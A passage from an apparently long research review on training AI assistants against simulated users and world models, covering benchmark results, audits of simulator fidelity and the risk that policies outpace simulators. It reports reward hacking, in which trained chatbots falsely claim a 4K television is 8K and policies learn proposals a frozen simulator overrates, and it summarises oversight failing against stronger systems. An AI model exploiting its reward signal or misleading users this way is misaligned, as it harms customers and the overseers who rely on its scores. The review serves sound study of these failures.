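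Conversations lasted up to five exchanges. Two other language models, given the user's goal, then scored the whole conversation from 0 to 10, and the assistant trained on their average score. There was no world model, and the reward didn't depend on anything the user did after the conversation. The experiment therefore can't compare hindsight with foresight, but it isolates the effect of the simulated user better than the shopping experiments do.

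### What real users preferred

The first test used WildBench, a set of 1,024 difficult tasks from real conversations, each with a checklist of what a good answer should contain. Three judge models not used in training applied the checklists.

| Simulator used in training | Checklist items satisfied | Win rate against the starting assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting assistant) | 51.1% | – |
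| Basic role-player | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Real-opening role-player | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Persona role-player | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% |

The fine-tuned simulator raised the checklist score by 10.4 points, and the basic role-player raised it by 2.5. Using real opening messages increased the role-player's gain to 5.5 points, and adding personalities increased it to 6.6, so more than half of the fine-tuned simulator's gain was available without any fine-tuning.

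Suh and colleagues then asked 283 people to write a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement with two of the assistants side by side. For at least five turns, each person chose the better of the two replies, and the conversation continued from there. People chose the assistant trained with the basic role-player over the starting assistant 50.6% of the time (95% interval 46.5% to 54.9%). They chose the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator over the starting assistant 58.1% of the time, and over the assistant trained with the role-player 57.3% of the time. The 95% intervals for these last two results are entirely above 50%.

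Training with the basic role-player produced almost no improvement that people noticed, though it didn't make the assistant detectably worse. This is a milder failure than the one in the shop, where training on immediate feedback led most customers to buy the wrong product. The human study left out the two better role-players, so it doesn't show whether people would notice an improvement with those.

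The choice of writing tasks probably favoured the fine-tuned simulator. On WildBench, its advantage over the basic role-player was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 points, and was not statistically significant in mathematics or coding. Participants also judged replies as they read them. Such judgements work fairly well for a blog post, but they measure preference rather than true utility, and they would not have revealed the false claim about the television.

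### Testing an assistant with a different simulator

A developer who tests an assistant with the same simulator that trained it can't tell a better assistant from one that has learned that simulator's habits. Suh and colleagues therefore tested every assistant with every simulator. They also added a second fine-tuned simulator, trained on later conversations with other OpenAI models, that they hadn't used to train any assistant. The scores come from the judges used in training and are rescaled to 0 to 100.

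| Simulator used in the test | Starting assistant | Trained with basic role-player | Trained with real-opening role-player | Trained with persona role-player | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic role-player | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Real-opening role-player | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Persona role-player | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
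| Fine-tuned simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned simulator | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Only scores in the same row are comparable, because some simulated users are easier to please than others. In the first row, the assistant trained with the basic role-player gains 20 points over the starting assistant and looks as good as any other. Tested with either fine-tuned simulator, it gains only about 12. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator gains at least 20 points in every row, including those for the four simulators it wasn't trained with.

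The first row also contains a small but real case of model exploitation, in which training with the basic role-player favoured an assistant that does worse on real users' tasks. The basic role-player scores its own trainee above the persona role-player's, 88.5 to 87.6, with margins of error of only 0.2. On WildBench, however, the persona role-player's trainee wins 56.6% of comparisons, and both fine-tuned simulators also score it higher.

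Suh and colleagues suggest that developers use tests like these as a cheap substitute for human studies. The table puts the assistants in roughly the right order, but it may exaggerate the gains. The assistant trained with the basic role-player still scores 12 points above the starting assistant with a realistic simulated user, yet real people were indifferent between the two. This may be partly because the human study covered only writing. The assistant may also have learned to please the judges, which were the same in every row, and changing the simulated user can't reveal errors the judges make consistently.

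When the fine-tuned simulator played the user, the gap between the assistants trained with the fine-tuned simulator and with the real-opening role-player widened as conversations continued. The gap stayed about the same when the real-opening role-player played the user, so a short test with a cooperative user would have missed most of the problem.

### Larger simulators

A bigger language model might make a better simulated user. Suh and colleagues repeated the training with larger or newer models in that role and tested the resulting assistants on WildBench.

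| Simulator used in training | Checklist items satisfied | Win rate against the starting assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persona role-player, Qwen2.5-14B | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Persona role-player, Qwen3-14B | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| Persona role-player, Qwen3-32B | 59.2% | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuned, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 67.9% |
| Fine-tuned, Qwen2.5-14B | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Fine-tuned, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.8% | 75.0% |

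They conclude that larger fine-tuned simulators gave a significant gain but larger role-players did not. They say this is because a more capable model writes more fluently but no more like a user, whereas fine-tuning gives a larger model real behaviour to learn from.

The contrast is a little less sharp than that. In a direct comparison, the assistant trained with the 32-billion-parameter role-player beat the one trained with Qwen3-14B 53.3% of the time, with a margin of error of 2.7 points, which just excludes a tie. Among the fine-tuned simulators, increasing the size from 7 to 14 billion parameters made no significant difference (51.9%), so the evidence that size helps comes from the step to 32 billion (56.8%). Suh and colleagues also trained only one assistant with each simulator, so their margins of error cover chance variation in the test tasks but not in training. A second training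 run might change differences of this size.

The advantage of real data over size is better supported. The assistant trained with the 14-billion-parameter fine-tuned simulator beat the one trained with the 32-billion-parameter role-player 57.4% of the time, even though the smaller simulator came from an older generation of models.

### Errors of unknown size

Both experiments compare better simulators with worse ones, but neither adds a known amount of error to a simulator. The closest either comes to measuring the error is the perplexity that Suh and colleagues report for their fine-tuned simulators. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, here real users' messages, so lower is better. It was 4.85 for the 7-billion-parameter simulator, 4.22 for the 14-billion one and 4.01 for the 32-billion one. Most of this improvement came between the 7- and 14-billion simulators, but the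 trained assistants improved mostly between the 14- and 32-billion ones. How closely a simulator imitates users' wording is therefore only a rough guide to how useful it is for training.

The shop would suit a more exact test because the listings give the right answer. A developer could start with correct outcomes and falsify a fixed share of them. Suppose the share is 20% and the reward for a purchase is 1 if the set is suitable and −1 if it isn't. If the false outcomes fall at random, the average reward is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for a suitable set and −0.6 for an unsuitable one, so honest advice still gets more reward. If they all fall on 4K sets whose listings give no resolution, the chatbot gets 1 for selling any of those sets, the same as for a suitable one.

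When Liang and colleagues switched to the smaller world model, they changed both how many errors it made and where those errors fell, but they measured neither. The drop from 0.18 to 0.12 therefore can't show which kind of error the policy encountered.

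## Audits against known truth: which simulator errors stay hidden

An audit compares the simulator with real people or with outcomes worked out exactly, so it can measure the errors that both training experiments left unmeasured. The audits so far suggest that a simulator's errors are harder to notice casually than a rater's, but much easier to measure if the auditor knows the truth and looks for the right kind of error.

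### Twenty raters and one simulator

Suppose 20 people rate 5,000 sales each, and one of them believes that every expensive television is 8K. Her mistake affects a twentieth of the data. If other raters see some of the same sales, the developer can notice that they disagree with her and ask why she approved a 4K set. A simulator with the same belief would repeat the mistake across all 100,000 sales, and nothing in the data would contradict it.

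Running the same simulator again won't expose the mistake either. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that a language model choosing between two answers repeated its verdict 86% of the time. In two earlier studies, people agreed with one another 66% and 81% of the time. A developer could easily mistake the model's consistency for accuracy.

Adding different models helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models pick the better of two answers and measured how far their errors coincided. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges provide about as much independent evidence as this many independent ones:

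n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges built from five small open models had errors with a correlation of 0.21, so they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were each right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. At that correlation, even a hundred judges would be equivalent to fewer than two. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that more accurate models share more of their errors. The models in these studies answered questions or compared answers instead of predicting consequences, so the exact figures may not apply to simulators.

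However, disagreement among raters does not reveal the error that simulated hindsight is supposed to fix. If the chatbot falsely tells 20 customers that set B is 8K, all 20 will probably believe it. Their ratings will agree, and a developer who questions them will hear the same false claim from each. Relatedly, *AltRA-Test* (2026) notes that a model that repeats people's errors will appear to be right on any test that uses human labels as its reference. People's individual quirks are easier to spot than a simulator's, but an error that the policy induces in every rater can be as hard to spot as the simulator's.

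### Rerunning the same customer

A developer can freeze a simulator, change one input and run it again, so the sales-talk check from the background section takes little effort. The same test on people requires a new group for each version, because a customer who has heard the plain description can't forget it before hearing the glowing one.

*GAUGE* (2026) tested 25 AI agents on the same tasks with the same scoring, using first one company's simulated user and then another's. The agents' ranking hardly changed, but their success rates did. A developer could therefore have some confidence in which agent was better, but not in how often it would succeed.

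A rerun shows what the simulator responds to but doesn't establish whether it is right. In *Memphis* (2026), developers built a simulated version of a job that an AI had attempted in the real world. A separate language model read every exchange with the world model and looked for places where the simulator had unfairly helped or hindered the agent. The developers fixed the problems in rounds until ten trials met conditions they had set in advance. They acknowledge that such audits can't establish whether the simulator's facts and rates match reality. To check this, they compared how often eight kinds of setback occurred in the simulation and in the real attempt, and six of the eight rates overlapped.

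### 451 people and 31 simulated customers

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the largest direct comparison of simulated users with people. It uses τ-bench, a test for customer-service agents in which a language model normally plays a customer with a typical task such as changing a flight or returning an order. In the study, 451 people played the customer in 165 tasks, with three conversations per task, and then 31 simulators played the same customers. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout.

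Their User-Sim Index is the average of six scores out of 100. Four of these cover behaviour: communication style, how the customer gives information, how she handles uncertainty and questions, and how she reacts when things go wrong. Each behaviour score averages several measures, and each measure compares the simulator's figure M with the human figure H:

score = 100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

For example, GPT-4o used a polite phrase in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of about 48.

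The fifth score compares the agent's success rates. Zhou, Sun and colleagues sort the tasks into five bands of difficulty, take the gap in each band between success with simulated and with real customers, and average the gaps, weighting each by its number of tasks. The last score measures how closely the simulator's answers to a survey about the service match people's answers. A selection of the results shows how these parts combine:

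| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reaction to errors | Survey answers | Gap in agent's success (lower is better) | Index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 97.4 | 0.081 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 74.3 | 0.119 | 76.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 39.9 | 74.1 | 58.5 | 59.9 | 73.9 | 0.339 | 62.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 72.7 | 0.081 | 60.3 |
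| HumanLM-opinion | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 61.6 | 0.192 | 46.9 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31. The index can hide the error that matters most to a particular developer. For example, GPT-3.5-turbo ranks above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although its estimates of the agent's success were about four times as far off. Zhou, Sun and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the index's parts separately.

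The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with real customers. Most general-purpose simulators gave it a higher success rate, up to 77.8%, which understates the failure rate by about two fifths. Simulated customers tended to volunteer every detail at the start and to suggest an alternative politely when the agent made a mistake. Real customers gave fragments, such as a name and a postcode, and repeated "Wrong reservation" when the agent made a mistake. The four models built specifically to imitate people gave the agent lower success rates than real customers did. Zhou, Sun and colleagues attribute the lower rates to the models' difficulty following the role-playing instructions, not to greater realism.

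Simulated feedback was also more positive than human feedback. GPT-5.1 rated how human the agent seemed 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-point scale, and rated its overall performance higher by 18% of the scale's range. But it rated task completion slightly lower than people did, by 0.15 points. The inflation matters for training only if it differs between good and bad service, and these averages don't show whether it does.

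The study also shows how hard it is to find a true answer to audit against. τ-bench scores a task by checking whether the company's database ends up in the expected state. People judged that the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations this check marked as failures, and that it had failed or only partially succeeded in 33% of those marked as successes. Neither verdict is quite the same as true utility, because some of the benchmark's tasks have known faults and the participants were playing a role. GPT-5 also screened the human conversations for quality, and in a check against one author's labels it rejected 6 of 40 acceptable ones. If it tended to reject conversations in which customers behaved oddly, the human data would underrepresent that behavior.

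Knowing about an error doesn't make it easy to fix. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human level of 11%. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human level of 6%. GPT-5-mini's index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its estimates of the agent's success got worse.

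### Missing customers and invented ones

Simulated users can also match real users on average without matching them individually. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared the whole range of behaviour. The researchers took 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, extracted each user's goals, and had 24 simulators pursue them. A language model then described how each user behaved, leaving out the subject matter. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each.

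A simulator can go wrong by missing behaviour that real users show or by inventing behaviour that they don't. KL divergence distinguishes the two because it depends on which group comes first. Suppose 20% of real customers walk out after a vague answer, but only 2% of simulated ones do. Measured from the real customers, the divergence is

0.2 × log(0.2 / 0.02) + 0.8 × log(0.8 / 0.98) ≈ 0.30

It is about 0.15 when measured from the simulated customers. The first figure is larger because it gives more weight to the customers the simulator misses.

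Mehri and colleagues also report Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats the two groups equally and is 0 when they match. To show how much real users vary, they paired each real conversation with another person's conversation that had a similar goal. The divergence between these two groups of real users was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the closest simulator on coding, with a divergence of 0.246, and it scored 0.466 on writing. It tended to miss terse, businesslike users and produced unrealistic users who were full of thanks, greetings and farewells.

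Part of the gap may come from the difference in assistants. The real users talked to older OpenAI models, while the simulated users talked to a newer Qwen model, and people adapt to the assistant they are using. The comparison between two groups of real users doesn't correct for this, since both groups came from WildChat.

Many simulators also resembled one another. In 30% of the comparisons between two simulators, the divergence was below 0.10, much closer than any of them came to people. Agreement between two simulators may therefore reflect a shared error. Mixing two simulators helped a little when they behaved differently, but not when they were similar. An equal mixture of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, for example, reduced the divergence from people on coding to 0.226.

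HumanLM-opinion had the lowest index of the 31 simulators in the customer-service study, but on coding it scored about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 0.247. A simulator that passes an audit on one task may do very badly on another task or on a different measure of resemblance.

A simulator can perfectly match how often real users behave in each way and still be inadequate for training, which depends on how users respond to different answers. Suppose 20% of real customers question the chatbot, and nearly all of them do so after a false claim. A simulated customer who questions 20% of claims at random would match the total, but would question false claims no more often than true ones, so its questions would not penalize lying. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) tested something similar by comparing conversations in which the assistant challenged a user's stated position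 with ones in which it endorsed it. The rate of pushback differed far less between the two for the main simulator, a GPT model, than for real users. Another GPT model and two Claude models were closer to real users.

### Faults planted on purpose

An auditor can test an audit by planting faults in a simulator and checking whether the simulator's score falls. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) did this with ten faults. The study started from real sessions in which people worked with an AI to make things such as web apps and games. A simulated user replayed each session twice, once normally and once with a fault, such as the wrong goal or an instruction to approve broken work.

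Three existing sets of measures detected six, five and six of the ten faults, even though a set got credit if just one of its measures reliably fell. All three missed a simulated user who favoured one agent, excusing its errors and giving it warmer feedback. Their combined scores were higher for simulated users who approved broken work, much like a customer who accepts a 4K television as 8K. Missing these two faults is worrying because a policy in training would benefit from both.

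Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' own measures caught all ten faults, but they designed those measures after seeing what other measures missed. Ten faults chosen by someone else would be a harder test. They also compared six simulators and found that none was best on everything. One ranked the agents most accurately, while another behaved most like real users.

### A robot push with 80 possible cases

One way to correct an error found in an audit is to show a judge two possible outcomes, ask which is closer to what happened, and train the simulator on the answers. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* that this method can badly distort an accurate simulator, even if the judge always tells the truth.

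The experiment uses a simulated robot arm that pushes a small cube towards a goal, past a protected object that neither the arm nor the cube may touch. A language model with 1.5 billion parameters reads a description of the layout and the push, then gives a probability for each of 12 outcomes. Each outcome specifies where the cube ends up, whether the cube or the arm touches the protected object, and whether the cube drops. Any contact with the protected object counts as a hazard, as does any drop.

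The description leaves out the friction (four possible values), the delay in the robot's controls (four) and a small error in the stated gap (five), so every push has 80 equally likely cases. Shi and colleagues ran all 80, which gave them the exact probability of each outcome. After the model was trained on such probabilities, its estimates of the chance of a hazard on new layouts were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points.

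They then trained the accurate model further on comparisons. For each one, they drew a real outcome, and a truthful judge picked whichever of two candidate outcomes was closer to it. The training used the Bradley–Terry formula, with the model's probabilities p in place of e^r:

loss = −log [ p(winner) / (p(winner) + p(loser)) ]

This moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that none of the 80 cases produced. The table shows results with 64 comparisons per push, or 64 real outcomes in the last row. Where a cell has two figures, they come from separate sets of feedback. Utility is 1 for a successful push, −3 for a hazard and 0 for refusing to push.

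| Further training | Probability on outcomes that never occurred | Most likely outcome correct | Acceptable pushes refused (share of all conditions) | Utility per 100 decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.8% | 95% | 1.7% | 13.2 |
| Comparisons, Bradley–Terry | 39.0%, 43.1% | 95%, 94% | 12.8%, 13.2% | 10.3, 10.3 |
| Same comparisons, judge's rule known | 0.5%, 0.6% | 94%, 91% | 1.7%, 1.5% | 13.4, 13.4 |
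| Real outcomes | 0.4% | 95% | 2.0% | 13.5 |

An audit that checked only the model's most likely outcome would have missed the change, because the distorted model looks as good on that measure as the one that learned from the same comparisons without the distortion.

### Why truthful comparisons mislead

For example, suppose a television arrives on Monday half the time and on Friday half the time, but never on Wednesday. A truthful judge comparing two predicted days picks the one closer to the actual delivery. Between Wednesday and Friday, the judge picks Wednesday if the television came on Monday, and Friday if it came on Friday. Wednesday therefore wins half of these comparisons, and by the same reasoning it wins half of those against Monday. Monday and Friday also split their comparisons evenly. Bradley–Terry training can reproduce these results only by giving all three days the same probability,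 so Wednesday gets one third.

Every comparison was correct, and a million more would lead to the same answer. An outcome wins by being closer than its rival to what happened, which doesn't require it to be likely. If Monday's true chance is 70% and the judge sees every pair equally often, the training assigns about 30% to Wednesday, when no sets can arrive, and only 17% to Friday, when three in ten do.

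The comparisons do contain the right answer, because if the set ever came on Wednesday, the judge would call Monday and Friday a tie, and that tie never appears. The Bradley–Terry loss ignores ties. Shi and colleagues' alternative finds the real outcomes that would have led the judge to give each verdict and raises their combined probability. But it needs the judge's exact rule, which nobody can write down for a person, so they present it as a diagnostic, not a practical remedy.

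### What the three audits measure

Shi and colleagues separate the size of the error, its cause and its cost.

The hazard probability readout adds up a frozen model's probabilities for all the hazards and compares the total with the truth. It also checks whether describing the same situation in different words changes the answer. In some earlier, less carefully controlled tests, reordering a description changed the hazard probability by an average of 2.8 points.

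The pre-update response audit requires predicting the feedback's effect before observing it. Shi and colleagues calculated that the Bradley–Terry objective should lead to a model with 37.9 points on outcomes that never occurred. With 64 or more comparisons per push, the trained models reached between 37.8 and 43.1. The calculation also predicted which outcomes would gain probability. This is strong evidence that the objective caused the shift, since the effects of random drift or too little data wouldn't match the calculation so closely. The effect of a single training step varied so much that predicting it worked little better than assuming no change.

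The fixed-threshold decision audit measures the effect on actions. The robot pushes only if the predicted chance of a hazard is at most 23%, a limit that Shi and colleagues chose for the model before the extra training. In one case the true chance was 20%, but the distorted model predicted 36.7%, so the robot did not push even though the true chance was within the limit.

The loss was modest partly because a wrong probability changes a decision only if the error moves it across the limit, and partly because the distorted model still ranked the situations by risk fairly well. Raising the limit to between 42% and 46% removed the loss, but finding the new limit required the true probabilities that the comparisons were supposed to replace. The loss against the undistorted alternative was 1.3 to 1.8 per 100 decisions on pushes the model hadn't trained on, and 3.2 on the others.

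The loss also depended on which outcomes received the misplaced probability. About half of it went to physically impossible outcomes, such as a cube that falls below the table and comes to rest on top of it. These all count as hazards, so they made the model too cautious. When Shi and colleagues removed the impossible outcomes, about 29 points of misplaced probability remained, but the average loss fell to 0.6 per 100 decisions. When they tripled the loss assigned to a hazard, the distorted model did better than the alternative at this amount of feedback, because its excessive caution became useful.

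The error might harm simulated hindsight more than it harmed the robot. With 40 points in the wrong place, two in every five simulated outcomes shown to a rater would be events that never happen. A policy in training also learns to favour whatever scores best, with no limit to adjust. The closest test in the study is the choice among several pushes, or none, for the same layout. There, the distorted model lost 4.7 to 5.9 points more than the alternative. Without the impossible outcomes, the difference was 1.6 points.

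### One setting, and a wider problem

Shi and colleagues call their finding "an existence result in one controlled setting". It shows that truthful comparisons can ruin an accurate simulator, but not how often this happens. They tested one task, one small model and one judge, a computer program that never made mistakes. They also left out a common DPO safeguard that keeps the model close to its starting point. But the outcome the objective favors doesn't depend on the model's size, so a larger model would be pushed the same way. The shift also appeared with a finer set of 252 cases and with several ways of choosing the candidates.

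A developer who corrects a simulator with people's comparisons can therefore put new errors into it, even if every comparison is truthful. In this experiment, the judge knew what had really happened, and training directly on the real outcomes worked well. A developer who has records of real outcomes should probably train on them directly instead of turning them into comparisons.

User simulators have a similar problem when developers build them from models trained on people's preferences. Suppose half of real customers reply "ok" and half write a friendly paragraph, and raters prefer the paragraph 88% of the time. By the formula from the background section, a model that initially matches the customers will write the paragraph 88% of the time after training at β = 1. Raters like the trained model's replies better, but it imitates the customers less accurately.

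In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) fitted models to answers that people had written, then trained them with DPO on people's votes on those answers. The models got better at predicting which answers people preferred but worse at predicting what people wrote. In a separate test, favouring the less popular answers or random ones also made the models less human-like, so the cause was favouring some answers over others, regardless of which ones.

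Whether alignment training makes a model worse at predicting people depends on the situation. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 models before and after this training on more than 10,000 human decisions. In games with repeated rounds, such as bargaining, the versions without alignment training predicted people better by nearly ten to one. In one-shot textbook games, the aligned versions did better. Advice that plays out over several exchanges is more like the repeated games. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that the loss of human-likeness is larger in newer models.

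Yuan and colleagues recovered the most human behaviour by training directly on what people wrote, which fits the success of Suh and colleagues' fine-tuned simulator. Developers have millions of messages to train on but far fewer records of what happened after someone took a chatbot's advice, so they will be most tempted to rely on comparisons for the world model.

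## Whether simulators keep pace with more capable policies

An audit measures a simulator's errors on one set of answers. Developers then train the policy further and later replace it with a more capable one, so a simulator that passed the audit may end up grading answers unlike any in that set.

### Measuring the gap

As before, write J_sim(π) for the utility the simulator predicts for a policy π, and J_real(π) for the utility users really get. The gap is

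gap(π) = J_sim(π) − J_real(π)

Suppose a developer trains a series of policies, each more capable than the last, against whatever simulator is in use at the time. Simulators keep pace if the gap, measured after each policy has finished training, does not grow along the series. The gap has to be measured after training because optimisation changes it. In the three-product shop, the gap was −0.02 before training and 0.83 after the heaviest training, with the same simulator.

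Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same quantity in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*. They split a policy's real performance into the predicted reward and a bias term, and note that training raises the predicted reward without measuring the bias.

The gap alone can be misleading. A simulator that overrates every answer by 0.3 has a large gap but doesn't harm training, while one that overrates bad answers and underrates good ones may have no gap. A developer should therefore also measure ranking accuracy, which is how often the simulator picks the better of two answers from the current policy (guessing would be right 50% of the time).

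### Why stronger models might predict better

Liang and colleagues allow the AI's own world model to supply the outcomes, so the simulator doesn't have to come from an aligned model. A chatbot that lies about set B may still predict correctly, when asked, that a customer who buys B will receive a 4K television. If models can predict well without being aligned, each stronger generation should give better-grounded feedback.

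The fast improvement in AI forecasting supports the view that simulators can keep pace with more capable policies. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) cites a proof by Richens and colleagues that any agent able to generalise across a broad enough range of tasks must have learned a world model. A more capable policy should then contain a better predictor, though developers may not be able to extract its predictions by prompting.

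Making simulators larger may not be enough for them to keep pace with more capable policies. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Zheng and colleagues in which language models predicted which of two machine-learning programs would score higher. Within one model family, accuracy stopped improving beyond 30 billion parameters. GPT-5.1 was right 58.8% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2 61.5%. Newer models may do better, but Lee and colleagues got higher accuracy by training a small, 9-billion-parameter model on 5,000 pairs of programs that had actually been run. It picked the better program in 79.4% of new pairs, compared with 53% to 62% for general-purpose models.

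### Why a stronger policy might pull ahead

A stronger policy can search through more possible answers, which widens the gap between simulated and true utility even when the simulator's errors are harmless. In the earlier selection model, with independent Gaussian errors as large as the real differences between answers, the best-looking of 10 answers has a simulated utility of about 2.18 and a true utility of 1.09. With 1,000 answers, these rise to 4.58 and 2.29. The gap roughly doubles, so the simulator has not kept pace, but users are also better off. Because a growing gap is a warning but doesn't prove harm, developers need to track true utility as well.

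More search is also a poor substitute for a better simulator. In a similar Gaussian model, Lee and colleagues calculate that a predictor with 61.5% ranking accuracy has to choose from 907 candidates to do as well as a predictor with 79.4% accuracy choosing from 8.

A stronger policy may also propose things that the simulator's data doesn't cover. The 79.4% accuracy figure includes test pairs with programs that also appeared in training pairs. On pairs where both programs were new, accuracy fell to 71.5%. All 26 tasks in the test also appeared in training, so accuracy could fall further on a new kind of task.

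Finally, a more capable policy can take on longer tasks, which give a simulator's errors more steps to build up, as the safe-horizon result showed. But actual performance doesn't always get worse as forecasts get longer. In *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 forecasts of different lengths for text-based science experiments (ScienceWorld) and website tasks (WebArena-Lite).

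| Forecast given to the agent | Success on ScienceWorld | Success on WebArena-Lite |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.6% | 72.7% |
| Next observation | 58.5% | 73.1% |
| Up to the next subgoal | 66.7% | 74.1% |
| Whole remaining task | 65.6% | 71.1% |

The longest forecast helped a lot with the science tasks, but on the websites it gave slightly worse results than no forecast. Wang and colleagues suggest that errors built up over the longer prediction. The differences on the websites are small and may be due to chance, and the experiment measured how useful the forecasts were, not how accurate.

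*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models supervision as a game between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, each with an Elo rating like a chess player's. In the model, a system's skill at a particular oversight game rises with its general ability, except when it is too weak to play or already as good as the game allows. The paper also examines nested oversight, in which weaker models supervise stronger ones over several levels. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, which in chess would give the stronger player an expected score of about 91%, oversight succeeded in 51.7% of cases in a debate game, 13.5% in the deception game Mafia, 10.0% in a game about backdoors in code and 9.4% in a war game. The rates fell further for stronger systems.

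These figures don't translate directly into error rates for simulators. In the games, the stronger side plays against the overseer, whereas a policy can't argue with a decoupled simulator and can find the simulator's mistakes only by trial. But the steep decline in three of the four games suggests a simulator that works for today's policy may fail with a much stronger policy.

### A frozen simulator

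Lin and colleagues tested the simplest arrangement, which keeps one simulator while the policy improves. Their policy, Qwen3.8-27B, proposes changes to the recipe for training a small language model, such as a different learning-rate schedule. Measuring how much a change actually improves the resulting model requires training that model, and Lin and colleagues estimate that a typical experiment would need 25,600 training runs, costing more than $16 million. They therefore had GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, predict the improvements after reading the records of 100 real runs.

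In one version of the experiment, those records never changed. The simulator ranked 72% of pairs of the policy's proposals correctly after 16 training steps, but only 37% after 128. By step 96, the predicted reward exceeded the real one by about 2.0 on a scale from −6 to 6.

Accuracy would fall towards 50% if the policy's proposals had become too similar to tell apart. A figure well below 50% suggests that the policy had learned to make proposals that the simulator overrates. In one case, the simulator predicted that a change to the optimiser would improve a family of models called NanoChat by between 0.7 and 1.25, but the change made them worse by 1.46. The share of the policy's NanoChat proposals that included this change had risen from 30% to 79% by step 64.

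A frozen simulator can still be useful before it reaches this point. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, trained agents to write programs for data-science competitions. Some agents trained on real scores and others only on a frozen simulator's predictions. Training on the predictions produced 56% to 71% of the improvement that training on real scores did. Someone who looked only at the final agents would consider the frozen simulator a moderate success, but wouldn't know whether more training would have helped or hurt.

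### A simulator trained for fidelity

Most of these simulators are general-purpose language models following a prompt. The Qwen Team instead trained language models specifically to predict what a computer environment will do next. The models cover seven kinds of environment, including command-line terminals, web browsers and Android phones. For example, given the history of a terminal session and a new command, they predict the exact text the terminal will print.

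Training used more than 10 million recorded sessions and had three stages:

1. Continued pre-training on recorded sessions and specialist texts teaches the model how environments respond to actions.
2. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to reason step by step before it predicts the next state.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards accurate predictions, with a score that combines a judge's marks against a rubric and automatic rule-based checks.

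The Qwen Team built AgentWorldBench to measure fidelity, using real sessions in which five leading models worked on nine existing benchmarks. The simulator predicts what the environment returned, and a judge compares the prediction with the real response on five dimensions. The team reports that its models clearly outperform leading general-purpose models on this test, and that agents trained with the simulator improved more than agents trained only in real environments.

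Part of that advantage comes from deliberately departing from reality, so the most faithful simulator is not always the most useful for training. For example, a developer can have the simulator return incomplete search results so that the agent learns to keep looking.

A simulator can also be accurate overall but wrong about the outcome that matters. Lee and colleagues construct an extreme example in which option 1 succeeds 80% of the time and option 2 succeeds 30% of the time. Each outcome report also contains ten irrelevant yes-or-no details, which are "yes" 10% of the time for option 1 and 90% for option 2. A simulator that must use one rate per option for everything in the report estimates about 16% for option 1 and 85% for option 2, so it always picks the worse option. Real language models are much more flexible, but a simulated delivery could similarly get the box, the courier and the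 date right and the resolution wrong.

AgentWorldBench measures how accurately a simulator predicts the results of actions that today's leading models take. Finding out whether the simulator keeps pace with more capable agents would require repeating the test on the actions of agents trained against it. The Qwen Team could also collect data more easily than developers who simulate the consequences of advice, because a terminal responds within seconds and a developer can record millions of its responses.

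### One model in both roles

If the simulator falls behind because the policy improves, a developer could use the same model for both, so that any general improvement would help both roles. Liang and colleagues' chatbot kept most of its gains when its own model also served as the world model.

This arrangement can stop the chatbot from lying about facts in the listings. But it can't give the simulator knowledge that the policy lacks, so it can't correct a mistake that the two share.

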